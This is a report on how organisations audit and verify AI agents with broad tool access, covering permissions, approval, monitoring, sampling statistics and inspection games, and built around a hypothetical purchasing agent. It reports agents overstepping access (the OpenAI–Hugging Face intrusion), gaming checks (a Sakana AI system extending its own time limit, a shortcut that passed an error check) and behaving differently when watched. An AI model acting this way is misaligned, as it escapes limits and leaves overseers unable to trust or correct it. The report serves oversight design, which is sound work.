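# How organisations audit and verify AI agents that have broad access to tools

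## What organisations delegate to AI agents and what an audit must establish

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are outside software such as a database, mail server, web browser or payment service. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text and leaves the rest to a person, an agent with the right tools can send an email, change a record or pay a bill itself. Organisations now let agents do all of these, often with nobody watching each step. An audit is one way to find out afterwards what happened. In an audit, someone other than the one who acted checks evidence of past actions against stated rules.

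The deployer is the organisation that gives an agent its task and access, while the developer is the company that trained the agent's underlying model. A deployer rarely sees everything its agent does. Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry, where one party to an arrangement has information that matters to the other but that the other cannot observe.

Most of what organisations delegate so far is software work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein also sorted the tools by what they do: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Over those sixteen months,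 action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, so the figures are better evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents did. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception.

### From task to trace

Suppose a firm runs a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, compares suppliers' prices, places orders, answers suppliers' emails and pays invoices. It makes 20,000 tool calls a day, or about one every four seconds. Of these, 400 are high-risk: payments, deletions and messages to people outside the firm. The rest are mostly lookups and routine updates to the firm's own records.

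Suppose a manager has told an agent to keep the warehouse stocked with packaging and to pay the invoices that match its orders. The firm has also given the agent credentials, which are passwords, keys or digital tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. The model receives this task together with a description of each tool. When an invoice arrives, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the amount (€4,200), the account to pay and the invoice. The software platform around the model attaches the credential and sends the request to the bank. The bank's reply goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly enough to include any request from a model that makes an outside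 system read, write, compute or transmit something. A stock lookup is therefore a tool call too, though its consequences differ from those of a payment.

Each step can leave records, which different parties hold. The platform may keep a transcript, which is the full sequence of the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Software on the platform, or on the systems the agent uses, writes logs, which are records of events. The bank's own entry for the €4,200 is a counterparty record, because the bank receives the call. At the end of the day the agent may also write the manager a summary of what it bought and paid. This summary is a self-report, which a model generates like any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that it matches the bank's entry.

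A credential is also different from authority. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take the requested action. The bank can verify that the payment arrived with the firm's valid token, but it cannot verify that anyone at the firm wanted the packaging. Authority passes from a person through the deployer's policies to the agent, then to any sub-agents it starts, and finally to the system that carries out the request. It can widen at any of these steps without anyone intending it.

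### What makes access broad

Access is broad when an agent can reach many systems, can write to them as well as read them, and can run for long stretches unattended. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, divides these properties into action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A firm can increase one without changing the other. An agent that may read any file but change none has a small action-space, however much autonomy it has. Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard have a very large action-space, because they can do nearly anything an employee could do on that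 computer.

The combination of tools an agent has matters more than the number of systems it can access. The purchasing agent can both read mail and make payments, so it could mistake a false invoice for a real one and pay it. An agent with only one of these abilities could not, because it would either be unable to pay the invoice or never see it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the better measurements of how long agents run unattended. Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. These were interactive sessions in which a user could step in, whereas a purchasing agent that starts work whenever an invoice arrives may go days without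 anyone in that position.

### Permissions, approval, monitoring and audit

People often use "oversight" for four activities that happen at different times and produce different evidence.

Permissions limit in advance what an agent can do. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, users of Claude's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so they can let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. However, permissions do not record what the agent did. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same objection to earlier work on formal contracts for agents, which specify what an agent may do.

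Approval is a person's consent to an action before it runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one form of approval in its agent service. The agent pauses before running a chosen function, and the person sees the function's name and the values the agent has filled in, then answers yes or no.

Monitoring happens while the agent works. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags or blocks some of it. Monitoring now overlaps with approval, because a second model can stand in for the person who approves actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe such a mode for OpenAI's coding agent, in which sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The second model "approves" actions in the product's vocabulary, but no person consents to them, so it belongs with monitors. An audit should establish its miss rate,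 the share of real violations it fails to flag.

An audit examines past actions and needs evidence good enough to support a verdict. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "auditability" for a system's capacity to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine compliance and assign responsibility. The paper also argues that audits are still necessary when blocking works well, because a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and when a person overrides a block, somebody will later want to know who did it and why. An audit must also, by definition, be independent. Under the protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must sign it, and no AI may issue it.

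### Five questions

An audit of tool use has to answer five questions, and each draws on different evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | For the €4,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Inventory of agents and credentials | Which agent used the token, and could anyone else have used it? |
| On whose authority? | Instructions, permissions and approvals in force at the time | Did they cover this supplier and this amount? |
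| What did the agent do? | Tool calls with their full arguments | What exactly did it ask the bank to pay, and to whom? |
| What effect did it have? | Counterparty records | Did the money leave, and who received it? |
| Did the agent report it truthfully? | Self-report set beside all of the above | Does the daily summary list the payment, with the right amount and reason? |

When several agents share a key, the bank's record doesn't identify which of them acted. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore begins with an inventory of agents, their credentials and the systems they act on, which the auditor compares with the firm's identity and password stores.

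It is harder to establish whether an action was authorised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. Its policy requires each email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approves on a separate server before the email is sent. The agent emails a document to a press address. Its log contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant. The email therefore broke the policy despite the click, and no record could establish what the person who clicked had understood. Payments raise the same difficulty. Google's payment protocol for agents records the information each participant saw, which helps in a dispute, but these records do not resolve the case of a purchase the user never approved (Fortune,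 *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, 2026).

What the agent did can also differ from the effect it had. A log may record that the agent queried a database but omit both the query and the answer. Nian and colleagues observe that the action is then recorded, but nobody can reconstruct it. Or the log may fully record a transfer that the bank rejected an hour later.

The five questions that Nian and colleagues give their auditor do not directly cover truthful reporting. They cover the action itself, the circumstances around it, its compliance with policy, the party responsible and the reliability of the records. On reliability, Nian and colleagues are mainly concerned that someone might alter the records. But an agent can write a false summary even when the logs are accurate, and a busy manager reads the summary rather than the logs.

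Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in some period met a policy. One authenticated violation contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, the purchasing firm might claim that all 400 of a day's high-risk calls met its policy. The firm would need complete records of all 400 to prove this, and a single payment that broke the policy would contradict it.

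### "Trust but verify" and its four conditions

Under a policy of "trust but verify", actions within an agent's permissions run by default without prior approval, and someone other than the agent later checks all or a sample of them against evidence. This is stricter than the loosest arrangement that IMDA describes, "agent operates, human observes", in which audits are optional. Despite its name, the policy need not involve trusting the agent. Zhang, for instance, designs a system that treats the agent as untrusted throughout and instead trusts the software that keeps the record.

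The policy makes sense only if the harm can be undone, the evidence survives, checking takes much less effort than doing the work, and someone acts on the results.

Whether harm can be undone depends partly on how soon someone checks for it. A deleted supplier file can be recovered only while a backup exists, so a firm that keeps backups for 30 days and audits every quarter will discover many deletions too late to reverse them. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls, and the model judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, the purchasing agent would make 160 irreversible calls a day. Its true number is probably higher, because nearly half the sample was software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version, while purchasing involves more money and more outside correspondence.

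Evidence survives if the agent cannot alter it and the firm keeps it for longer than the interval between audits. An agent can alter evidence without any bad intent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes a scenario in which an insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission for both tasks and carries them out.

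Some audit questions take far more work to answer than others. Software can match a payment to an order, an invoice and a bank entry with little effort. Checking whether the agent chose the right supplier may mean comparing the suppliers again, and a firm that does this every time saves no labour by delegating the comparison. Long, repetitive and loosely structured logs add to the work.

Someone must act on findings, and organisations take this condition for granted more easily than any other. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security staff at OpenAI had noticed a warning sign weeks earlier and advised that the work need not stop. The people who led a later response did not know about the warning sign. Detection had worked,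 at least in part, but the finding never reached anyone who both understood it and had the authority to halt the agents.

### The case for asking first

Under the rival policy, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and a person must approve any consequential action. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend roughly this approach. They tell organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

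Their argument is strongest in a scenario similar to that of the purchasing firm. To reduce friction, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An outsider later takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, and can then change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness in checking afterwards. An auditor who compares actions with permissions will find nothing wrong if the permissions were too wide to begin with. Requiring approval beforehand can also prevent harm that nobody can undo.

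Having a person approve every call is difficult at high volume. At one minute per call, approving all 20,000 takes 333 hours a day, the full working day of about 42 people. Approving only the 400 high-risk calls takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which one person could manage, though perhaps not attentively. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale and warns that constant requests wear approvers down. Approving calls one at a time also misses their combined effect. Ten payments of €900 can each pass under a €1,000 limit, and only someone looking at the whole day would notice a €9,000 order. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name bounds on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access.

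The policies conflict less than this suggests, because narrow permissions also help a firm that checks afterwards by reducing what the audit has to cover. They differ mainly on consequential actions that the agent's task requires, and a firm can sort those by type. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, does this with its own IT requests, according to a case study that IMDA published. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% wait for an engineer's sign-off, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The reviewer reads reasoning that the agent itself produced, which is weak evidence of whether the agent reported truthfully. Dayos also counts access requests as fully reversible, although a person whose access is withdrawn still knows what they read.

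The purchasing agent's 400 calls could be sorted the same way. A payment can run before review if the bank will recall it until evening and someone checks it by the afternoon. A deletion can run before review if the backup is kept for longer than the interval between audits. A message to a supplier can't be recalled, so it needs approval before it is sent or a monitor that can block it.

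## Economic theory: what the deploying organisation cannot see

The purchasing firm can sort its 400 high-risk calls because each one is visibly a payment, a deletion or a message. The firm cannot as easily see whether the agent compared suppliers properly before ordering, or whether it had read something that should have stopped a payment. Economists have studied the same difficulty among people since the 1970s, as the principal-agent problem. A principal is anyone who delegates a task, such as a client or an employer. In economics the agent is usually a person, such as a lawyer or an employee, who may depart from what the principal wants in ways the principal cannot easily discover. Agency costs are the resulting losses plus the cost of supervision.

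### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two forms of the principal-agent problem. In hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, so an employer who sees a salesman's poor month cannot tell idleness from weak demand. In hidden information, the principal may see every action but lack a fact needed to judge it. A client can watch an investment adviser's trades without knowing what the adviser knew when making them.

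Both forms arise at the purchasing firm. Suppose the agent's daily summary lists an order for boxes at "the best of five quotes". The firm can see the order, but whether the agent requested five quotes or only one is a hidden action. If the agent passes over the cheapest quote, the firm can see that it paid more, but only the agent has read the email in which the cheaper supplier admitted to a three-week delay. The firm needs a record of the agent's tool calls to check how many quotes it requested. To judge whether the agent had good reason to pay more, the firm also needs the results of those calls, which contain what the agent had read by the time it ordered.

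The deploying organisation can also lack information before the work starts. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a firm choosing an AI agent to an employer interviewing a candidate who knows more about their own weaknesses than the employer does. But a candidate knows roughly what they can do, whereas a given model may never have been tried on the firm's invoices. The common law requires a human agent to tell the principal material facts that the agent knows or should know. Kolt points out that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" in this sense, and that whether the agent communicates this knowledge accurately is an open scientific question.

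### Paying to check only some reports

A complete transcript lets the firm see much of what would otherwise be hidden, if it pays someone to read it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) works out when such a payment is worthwhile.

In Townsend's model, an investor and a borrower agree terms before the borrower's project pays off. Only the borrower will see the return, unless someone pays for a check, which always reveals the truth. The contract specifies which returns lead to a check and how much the borrower hands over in each case. Write *y* for the return, *g(y)* for the payment to the investor and *k* for the cost of a check. The contract works only if it meets two conditions:

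- Where nobody checks, *g(y)* equals a fixed sum *C*. If the borrower owed 100 after a good year and 80 after a fair one, and nobody checked either, it would always report a fair year.
- Where someone does check, *g(y)* + *k* is less than *C*. Otherwise the borrower would rather pay the fixed sum than ask for the check.

Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract that meets both conditions is ordinary debt, which requires a check only when returns fall below some threshold. A firm that owes 100 pays 100 whether it earned 130 or 180, and nobody inspects its books. If it earns 70, it declares bankruptcy, its books are inspected at a cost of 5, and the investor receives perhaps 60. If this happens one year in ten, the parties spend an average of 0.5 a year on checking, instead of the 5 they would spend if the books were inspected every year. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure,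 because the policyholder absorbs small losses and the insurer investigates only when there is a claim.

The investor doesn't have to trust the borrower's report of a good year, because it can count the 100 it receives and is owed the same amount whether the firm earned 130 or 180. The purchasing firm can likewise leave a transcript unread when it can easily confirm the result it cares about, namely that the ordered number of boxes is in the warehouse and the price is below an agreed ceiling. It should look more closely when the count falls short, or when the agent gives a reason for exceeding the ceiling, such as a €300 freight surcharge.

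The model fits AI agents less well where it relies on the borrower to ask for a check. Townsend's borrower asks because he knows that the year was bad and gains by admitting it. An agent that has misread an invoice will usually report an ordinary payment, because it has not detected the mistake. Something outside the agent therefore has to trigger the check, such as a bank entry that matches no order. Real checks are also fallible. Holmstrom (1979) discusses earlier work on monitors that detect a shirking employee only with some probability. Townsend found that even with perfect checks, checking at random can do better than a fixed rule.

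### Who knows what

The transcript does not contain everything the deployer needs to know. The rest is spread among the developer, the deployer itself, the agent and the owner of the system the agent acts on. The deployer can try to fill each gap with a record, a test, or a contract that obliges someone else to supply the information.

| Gap | Who is best placed to know | Record | Test | Contract |
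|---|---|---|---|---|
| How training shaped the model | Developer, in part | No | Partly, by trying the firm's own tasks | Partly, through disclosure and notice of changes |
| The firm's business context, which the agent lacks | Deployer | Partly, through written rules | Partly, by replaying past cases | No |
| Why the agent chose an action | Nobody with certainty | Partly, through written reasoning | Partly, by repeating runs with one fact changed | Only access to the reasoning |
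| What a call really did | Owner of the system | Yes, the counterparty record | No | Yes, where it secures that record |

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call the most advanced models "doubly-inscrutable" because nobody fully understands how large neural networks produce their outputs, and because companies train these models in secret, so outsiders don't know what went into them. A contract with the developer can address the secrecy but not the lack of understanding. Kolt doubts that information about a model, even if the developer provides it, would do much to help people understand an agent built on it.

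Testing is more practical for most deployers. The purchasing firm could run the agent on 200 old invoices and count its errors. It would learn little about how the agent handles invoices unlike those 200, and the result might no longer hold once the developer changed the model. A contract clause requiring the developer to give notice of model changes is therefore probably more useful to an ordinary deployer than a description of the training data.

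**Business context.** Here the agent, rather than the organisation, lacks information. Kolt uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not say which platform to use, what to sell or which sales methods are acceptable. Hadfield and Koh compare a similar problem, specifying goals in training, to writing a contract, which can never cover every contingency.

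The purchasing firm can write down that it is in a legal dispute with one supplier, if someone thinks to do so. Running last year's orders through the agent would uncover some of the rules nobody thought of, because each case where the agent and the human buyer chose differently may point to one. Developers could also train agents to be uncertain about what the principal wants, so that they ask more often, but each question uses some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

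**The agent's reasoning.** Kolt cautions that the written reasoning in a transcript may not reflect how the model reached its decision. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) consider explanations that a model writes after the fact a poor substitute for an audit. Reasoning written before a tool call is somewhat better evidence, since it was at least among the inputs to the decision.

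The firm can also test the agent's stated reason. If the agent wrote that it chose the more expensive supplier because of a delivery delay, the firm can repeat the task with the delay removed. If the agent still picks that supplier in most runs, the delay was probably not the reason.

The bank has a record of whether the money moved, and its contract with the firm entitles the firm to a statement. Passi and Singh advise deployers to insist on similar rights before they adopt an agent: access to the logs of an incident, independent assessment, and fixed periods for keeping data. These terms would bind the agent's supplier, but if the agent filled in a form on the website of a third party with no contract with the deployer, the deployer may have no way of getting that party's record.

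An outside party that receives an agent's calls also lacks information, since it can't see the task behind them and may not know whose agent made them. Hadfield and Koh wrote in late 2025 that agents still had no identification and registration system comparable to those for people and firms.

Even when all the evidence exists, nobody may combine it. Singh describes how the same activity in the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face could look like odd model behaviour to a researcher reading a transcript, suspicious use of credentials to a security system, and a faulty service to an infrastructure operator, while to Hugging Face it was an intrusion.

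### How far an agent resembles an employee

Employers have long managed despite these gaps, partly because employees respond to incentives, make mistakes independently of one another and understand a good deal that nobody tells them. How much of economic theory carries over to AI agents depends on whether the agents do the same.

An employer who cannot watch an employee can still offer a bonus or threaten dismissal. Kolt argues that these incentives do not carry over to AI agents, because the agents do not value money or freedom by default. Building in such values could create a new problem, since an agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with the firm. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack ability rather than motivation, which penalties do not correct.

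Hadfield and Koh see an advantage in the same difference. Most people dislike work, but designers can in principle train agents not to shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. Doing so in practice may be much harder, and they warn in the same chapter that we cannot be sure what an agent is optimising.

An agent can also cut corners without disliking work. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted error, and the scientists noticed the problem only when they reviewed the procedure. A lazy assistant might have taken the same shortcut, but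 an employer who assumed that shirking requires a motive would not have checked the agent for it.

Kolt's point about incentives also needs a qualification, because training rewards can partly serve the purpose of wages. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to solve programming problems and another to check its answers, while a third program kept adjusting the rewards for both. By "incentive" they mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. The method reduced hallucinations, meaning confident but wrong answers, by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. In their analysis, heavier penalties discourage bad answers but also weaken the checker's incentive to check, because there are fewer bad answers left to catch.

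So far the evidence comes from small models writing code. More importantly for the purchasing firm, whoever trains the model controls these rewards. The firm has more influence over the companies that sell it the agent, which do have money and reputations to lose.

**Reputation.** Employees behave well partly to protect their future job prospects. Hadfield and Koh note that records of past conduct can support cooperation because others can see and punish bad behaviour. A firm could keep such a record for an agent, but it would describe a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and an update could immediately make it obsolete. The record would also have to be hard to falsify. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants who can manipulate their records.

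If 20 human buyers each independently have a one-in-twenty chance of misreading a new invoice format, on average one will misread it, and a colleague may well notice. But 20 copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to misread it together. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not average out and can spread across firms that use the same agent.

This partly helps an auditor, because an error in one copy's work is a strong hint about where to look in the work of the other 19, and one correction may fix them all. But it also means a firm gains less than it might expect from having one copy check another. Kolt makes the related point that AI monitors are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they watch.

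A human buyer told to cut packaging costs knows without being told that cancelling the fire extinguishers is off limits. Hadfield and Koh explain that people leave much out of contracts and rely on shared norms to fill the gaps. They treat how to build agents that can do this as an open question.

Passi and Singh give an example from Sakana AI, a company that built a system to automate scientific research. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Most junior researchers would understand that they shouldn't change a limit set by their supervisor. People misjudge such things too, and agents have one advantage. Once the firm writes a rule down, it can give the rule to every copy of an agent at once, while know-how passes slowly from one employee to another.

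Deployers of agents have some advantages over employers. Kolt observes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and can read an agent's intermediate reasoning, and that researchers can run experiments on agents that they could not run on people. An employer cannot read every note an employee made on the way to a decision, or put the employee through the same situation 50 times.

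Using these advantages takes effort. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading the log for this one trivia question would take half an hour.

Repetition also has limits, because a model's output can vary from run to run and prices and websites change in the meantime. The firm gets an error rate rather than an exact replay, but that is still very useful. If the biologists had rerun the fly task on other recordings, the shortcut would probably have shown up in the answers, because a single fly seldom matches the average of its group.

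### Delegated discretion

Without pay or reputation to rely on, the deployer depends more heavily on limits, records and tests, and on people who can act on what these reveal. Passi and Singh's argument is mostly about those people. It starts by distinguishing between delegating an action and delegating discretion, by which they mean the judgement about how to carry out a task. "Pay this invoice" delegates an action, while "Keep the warehouse stocked" also delegates discretion, because the agent has to decide what counts as stocked, make a plan and carry it out. It might plan for a year's supply when the manager meant a month's, or plan correctly but order pallets instead of boxes.

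An agent's discretion is harder to audit than its actions, because judging a plan requires a standard for how the work should be done and a person who knows it. The lead researcher on the fly project called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", a flaw that only someone who knew the lab's methods could see.

The fallacy in the report's title is the belief that putting a person in the loop is enough. Passi and Singh argue that the person must also know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the products they observed, companies tended to emphasise intervention, with features such as pause buttons and approval prompts, partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. A person who cannot tell when to use these features becomes what the automation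 researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Detecting a failure is therefore not enough to govern it. Kolt makes a similar point about monitoring, which identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. Singh's account of the OpenAI incident suggests that detection can even be falsely reassuring. When the agents disrupted a shared software service, staff took it offline and fixed the vulnerability they had found, and the evaluations resumed. Singh worries that people can treat repairing the service as reason enough to carry on, without asking what the failure implied about the evaluation as a whole.

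The evidence for this position is uneven. The fieldwork comes from a laboratory whose job was to test agents on scientific tasks, where a wrong method can easily go unnoticed when the number is right. Much of a purchasing agent's work is simpler to check, because an invoice either matches an order or it doesn't. The claims about authority inside organisations rest more on argument and the OpenAI case than on fieldwork.

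The best reply is that detection is quite an effective control when it is fast and has consequences. OpenAI has since tested its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, on the Hugging Face incident. According to Singh, the company reports that security staff would have received a warning over a day before the agents broke in. A day is plenty of time to stop an agent. But the result is suggestive at most, because the company ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood, and the monitoring was not running during the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and staff had already seen one warning sign and let the work continue.

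Kolt concedes in a footnote that monitoring may also change how agents behave, citing studies of human managers. With AI agents, this would have to happen indirectly, as deployers tighten permissions and developers retrain models on the failures that monitors find.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the deployer decides in advance what a finding will trigger. The purchasing firm could suspend the agent's bank access whenever a payment matches no order, and allow only a named finance manager to restore it, with a written reason. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun. But if the agent makes 200 payments a day and 1% of them fail to match for innocent reasons, it will lose access about twice a day. The firm might do better to freeze payments only to the supplier concerned, unless mismatches spread to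 other suppliers.

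## Statistical and game theory: how many actions to check, and which

A rule for freezing payments has no effect until somebody finds a bad payment, and the purchasing firm doesn't have enough staff to check all 20,000 tool calls its agent makes each day. Suppose they can check 200. If they pick calls at random, what they learn depends mainly on how rare violations are.

### The chance that a sample contains a violation

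Let *p* be the share of calls that break a rule. One call picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, all *n* of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one call in 10,000 breaks a rule, which comes to about two violations a day. The chance that a day's 200 checks include at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

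For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is about −*p*, so the firm needs about 3/*p* checks. Here that is 30,000 checks, which would take 150 days, and by then the agent will have committed about 300 violations.

By the same arithmetic, if *n* random checks find nothing, the firm can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/*n*. After a day of 200 checks with no violations found, that limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so there could still be up to about 300 violations a day.

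All this assumes that the checkers recognise every violation in what they check. If they miss one in three, the firm needs 50% more checks for the same confidence, or 225 days instead of 150.

Random sampling is good at catching a sudden, widespread failure but poor at catching a few violations each day. Two violations a day add up to 730 a year. If all 730 happened on a single day, perhaps because an update changed how every copy of the agent read a form, that day's 200 checks would almost certainly include one.

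### Checking some calls more than others

The firm can find dangerous violations much sooner if it knows where they are likely to be. Suppose one violation a day falls among the 400 high-risk calls. If staff draw their 200 checks from all 20,000 calls, they have a 1% chance of including that violation. If they draw all 200 from the high-risk calls, the chance is 200 in 400, or 50%. (The formula above would give 39%, because it treats the sample as a small part of the whole.) After five days of checking only high-risk calls, staff have a 97% chance of having found at least one violation, whereas sampling all calls equally takes about 300 days to reach 95%.

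If the firm checks only the high-risk calls, nobody looks at the other 19,600, and the firm may be wrong about which calls are risky. A sensible compromise is to split the checks, say 100 for each group. The raw results will then exaggerate the overall violation rate if high-risk calls go wrong more often, because they make up half the sample but only 2% of the traffic.

Reweighting corrects this. Each violation found counts as one divided by the probability of checking that call. The firm checks a quarter of the high-risk calls, so a violation among them counts as 4. It checks one routine call in 196, so a violation there counts as 196. Suppose the staff find six high-risk violations and one routine one in 30 days. The estimate is 6 × 4 + 196 = 220 violations in 600,000 calls, or 0.037%. The raw share, seven in 6,000, is more than three times as high.

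The estimate is unbiased as long as every call has some chance of being checked. A violation that the firm checks with probability π adds 1/π to the estimate if the firm checks it and nothing otherwise, so it adds one on average. But the estimate can be very unstable. Here, a single routine violation accounts for 196 of the 220, and the estimate would have been 24 if the sample had missed it.

### When flags outrun the people who read them

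Human checks are expensive, so firms often have software check first. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who suspects an AI provider of quietly substituting a cheaper model. The customer looks at a rough signal, such as the length of an answer, and pays for a careful evaluation only when the signal warrants it.

The same idea works on agents' transcripts, at least in simulation. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) added a light screening step before a full AI audit and ran ten attacks in each of two simulated systems. The audit caught every attack with or without screening, but with screening it processed 82% less text in one system and 86% less in the other. Ten catches out of ten are weak evidence, though, because by the sampling formula an auditor that misses a quarter of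 such attacks would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Automated screening can also flag more cases than people can review. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor firms, and finds that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, its false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively it detects.

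Suppose again that two of the purchasing firm's 20,000 daily calls are violations, and that staff can review 100 flagged calls a day, chosen at random.

| Monitor | Flags a day | Share of flags reviewed | Share of violations staff find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of violations and 1% of clean calls | 202 | 50% | 45% |
| Flags all violations and 1% of clean calls | 202 | 50% | 50% |
| Flags 90% of violations and 0.5% of clean calls | 102 | 98% | 88% |

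Making the monitor's detection perfect adds five percentage points, while halving its false alarms nearly doubles the number of violations that staff find. A firm that buys a more sensitive monitor without hiring reviewers may therefore gain very little, and could end up worse off if the monitor also raises more false alarms.

### When the agent responds to checking

So far we have assumed that violations, like faults on a production line, occur at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects. But a human buyer who takes kickbacks can stop when checks become frequent. An AI agent may also behave differently when it expects a check, if its training or instructions lead it to do so.

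Let *a* be the probability that the firm audits a given action, *d* the probability that the audit detects a violation, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from violating. A violation does not pay when

*a* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

The economist Gary Becker made this condition the starting point of the economics of enforcement in 1968. If a kickback is worth €1,000, the penalty is €20,000 and audits detect 80% of kickbacks, the firm must audit more than 1,000 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 6.25%, of purchases for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

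However, if the buyer never took kickbacks, the firm would have no reason to keep auditing, and once it stopped, kickbacks would pay again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and in its equilibrium both sides act at random. The firm audits 6.25% of purchases, the rate at which the buyer neither gains nor loses on average by taking a kickback. If an audit costs €8 and detecting a kickback saves the firm €2,000, the buyer takes a kickback on 0.5% of purchases, the rate at which an audit saves the firm as much on average as it costs (0.005 × 0.8 × €2,000 = €8).

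Raising the penalty does not reduce kickbacks in this equilibrium. If *F* doubles, the firm halves its audits and the kickback rate stays at 0.5%, because that rate depends only on the firm's own costs and savings. Lowering the cost of an audit to €4 does halve kickbacks. The same logic applies to the weakened checker in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis.

The firm can solve this problem by committing to an audit rate. If it announces that it will audit 7% of purchases and sticks to it, kickbacks never pay. Its auditors will then find nothing, and someone will eventually propose cutting their budget. That would be a mistake if the audits are deterring the kickbacks.

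### Which reports to check

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out which audit policy an auditor should commit to when different claims bring different rewards. Their "agents" are applicants for benefits or credit, and the auditor assumes they will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor.

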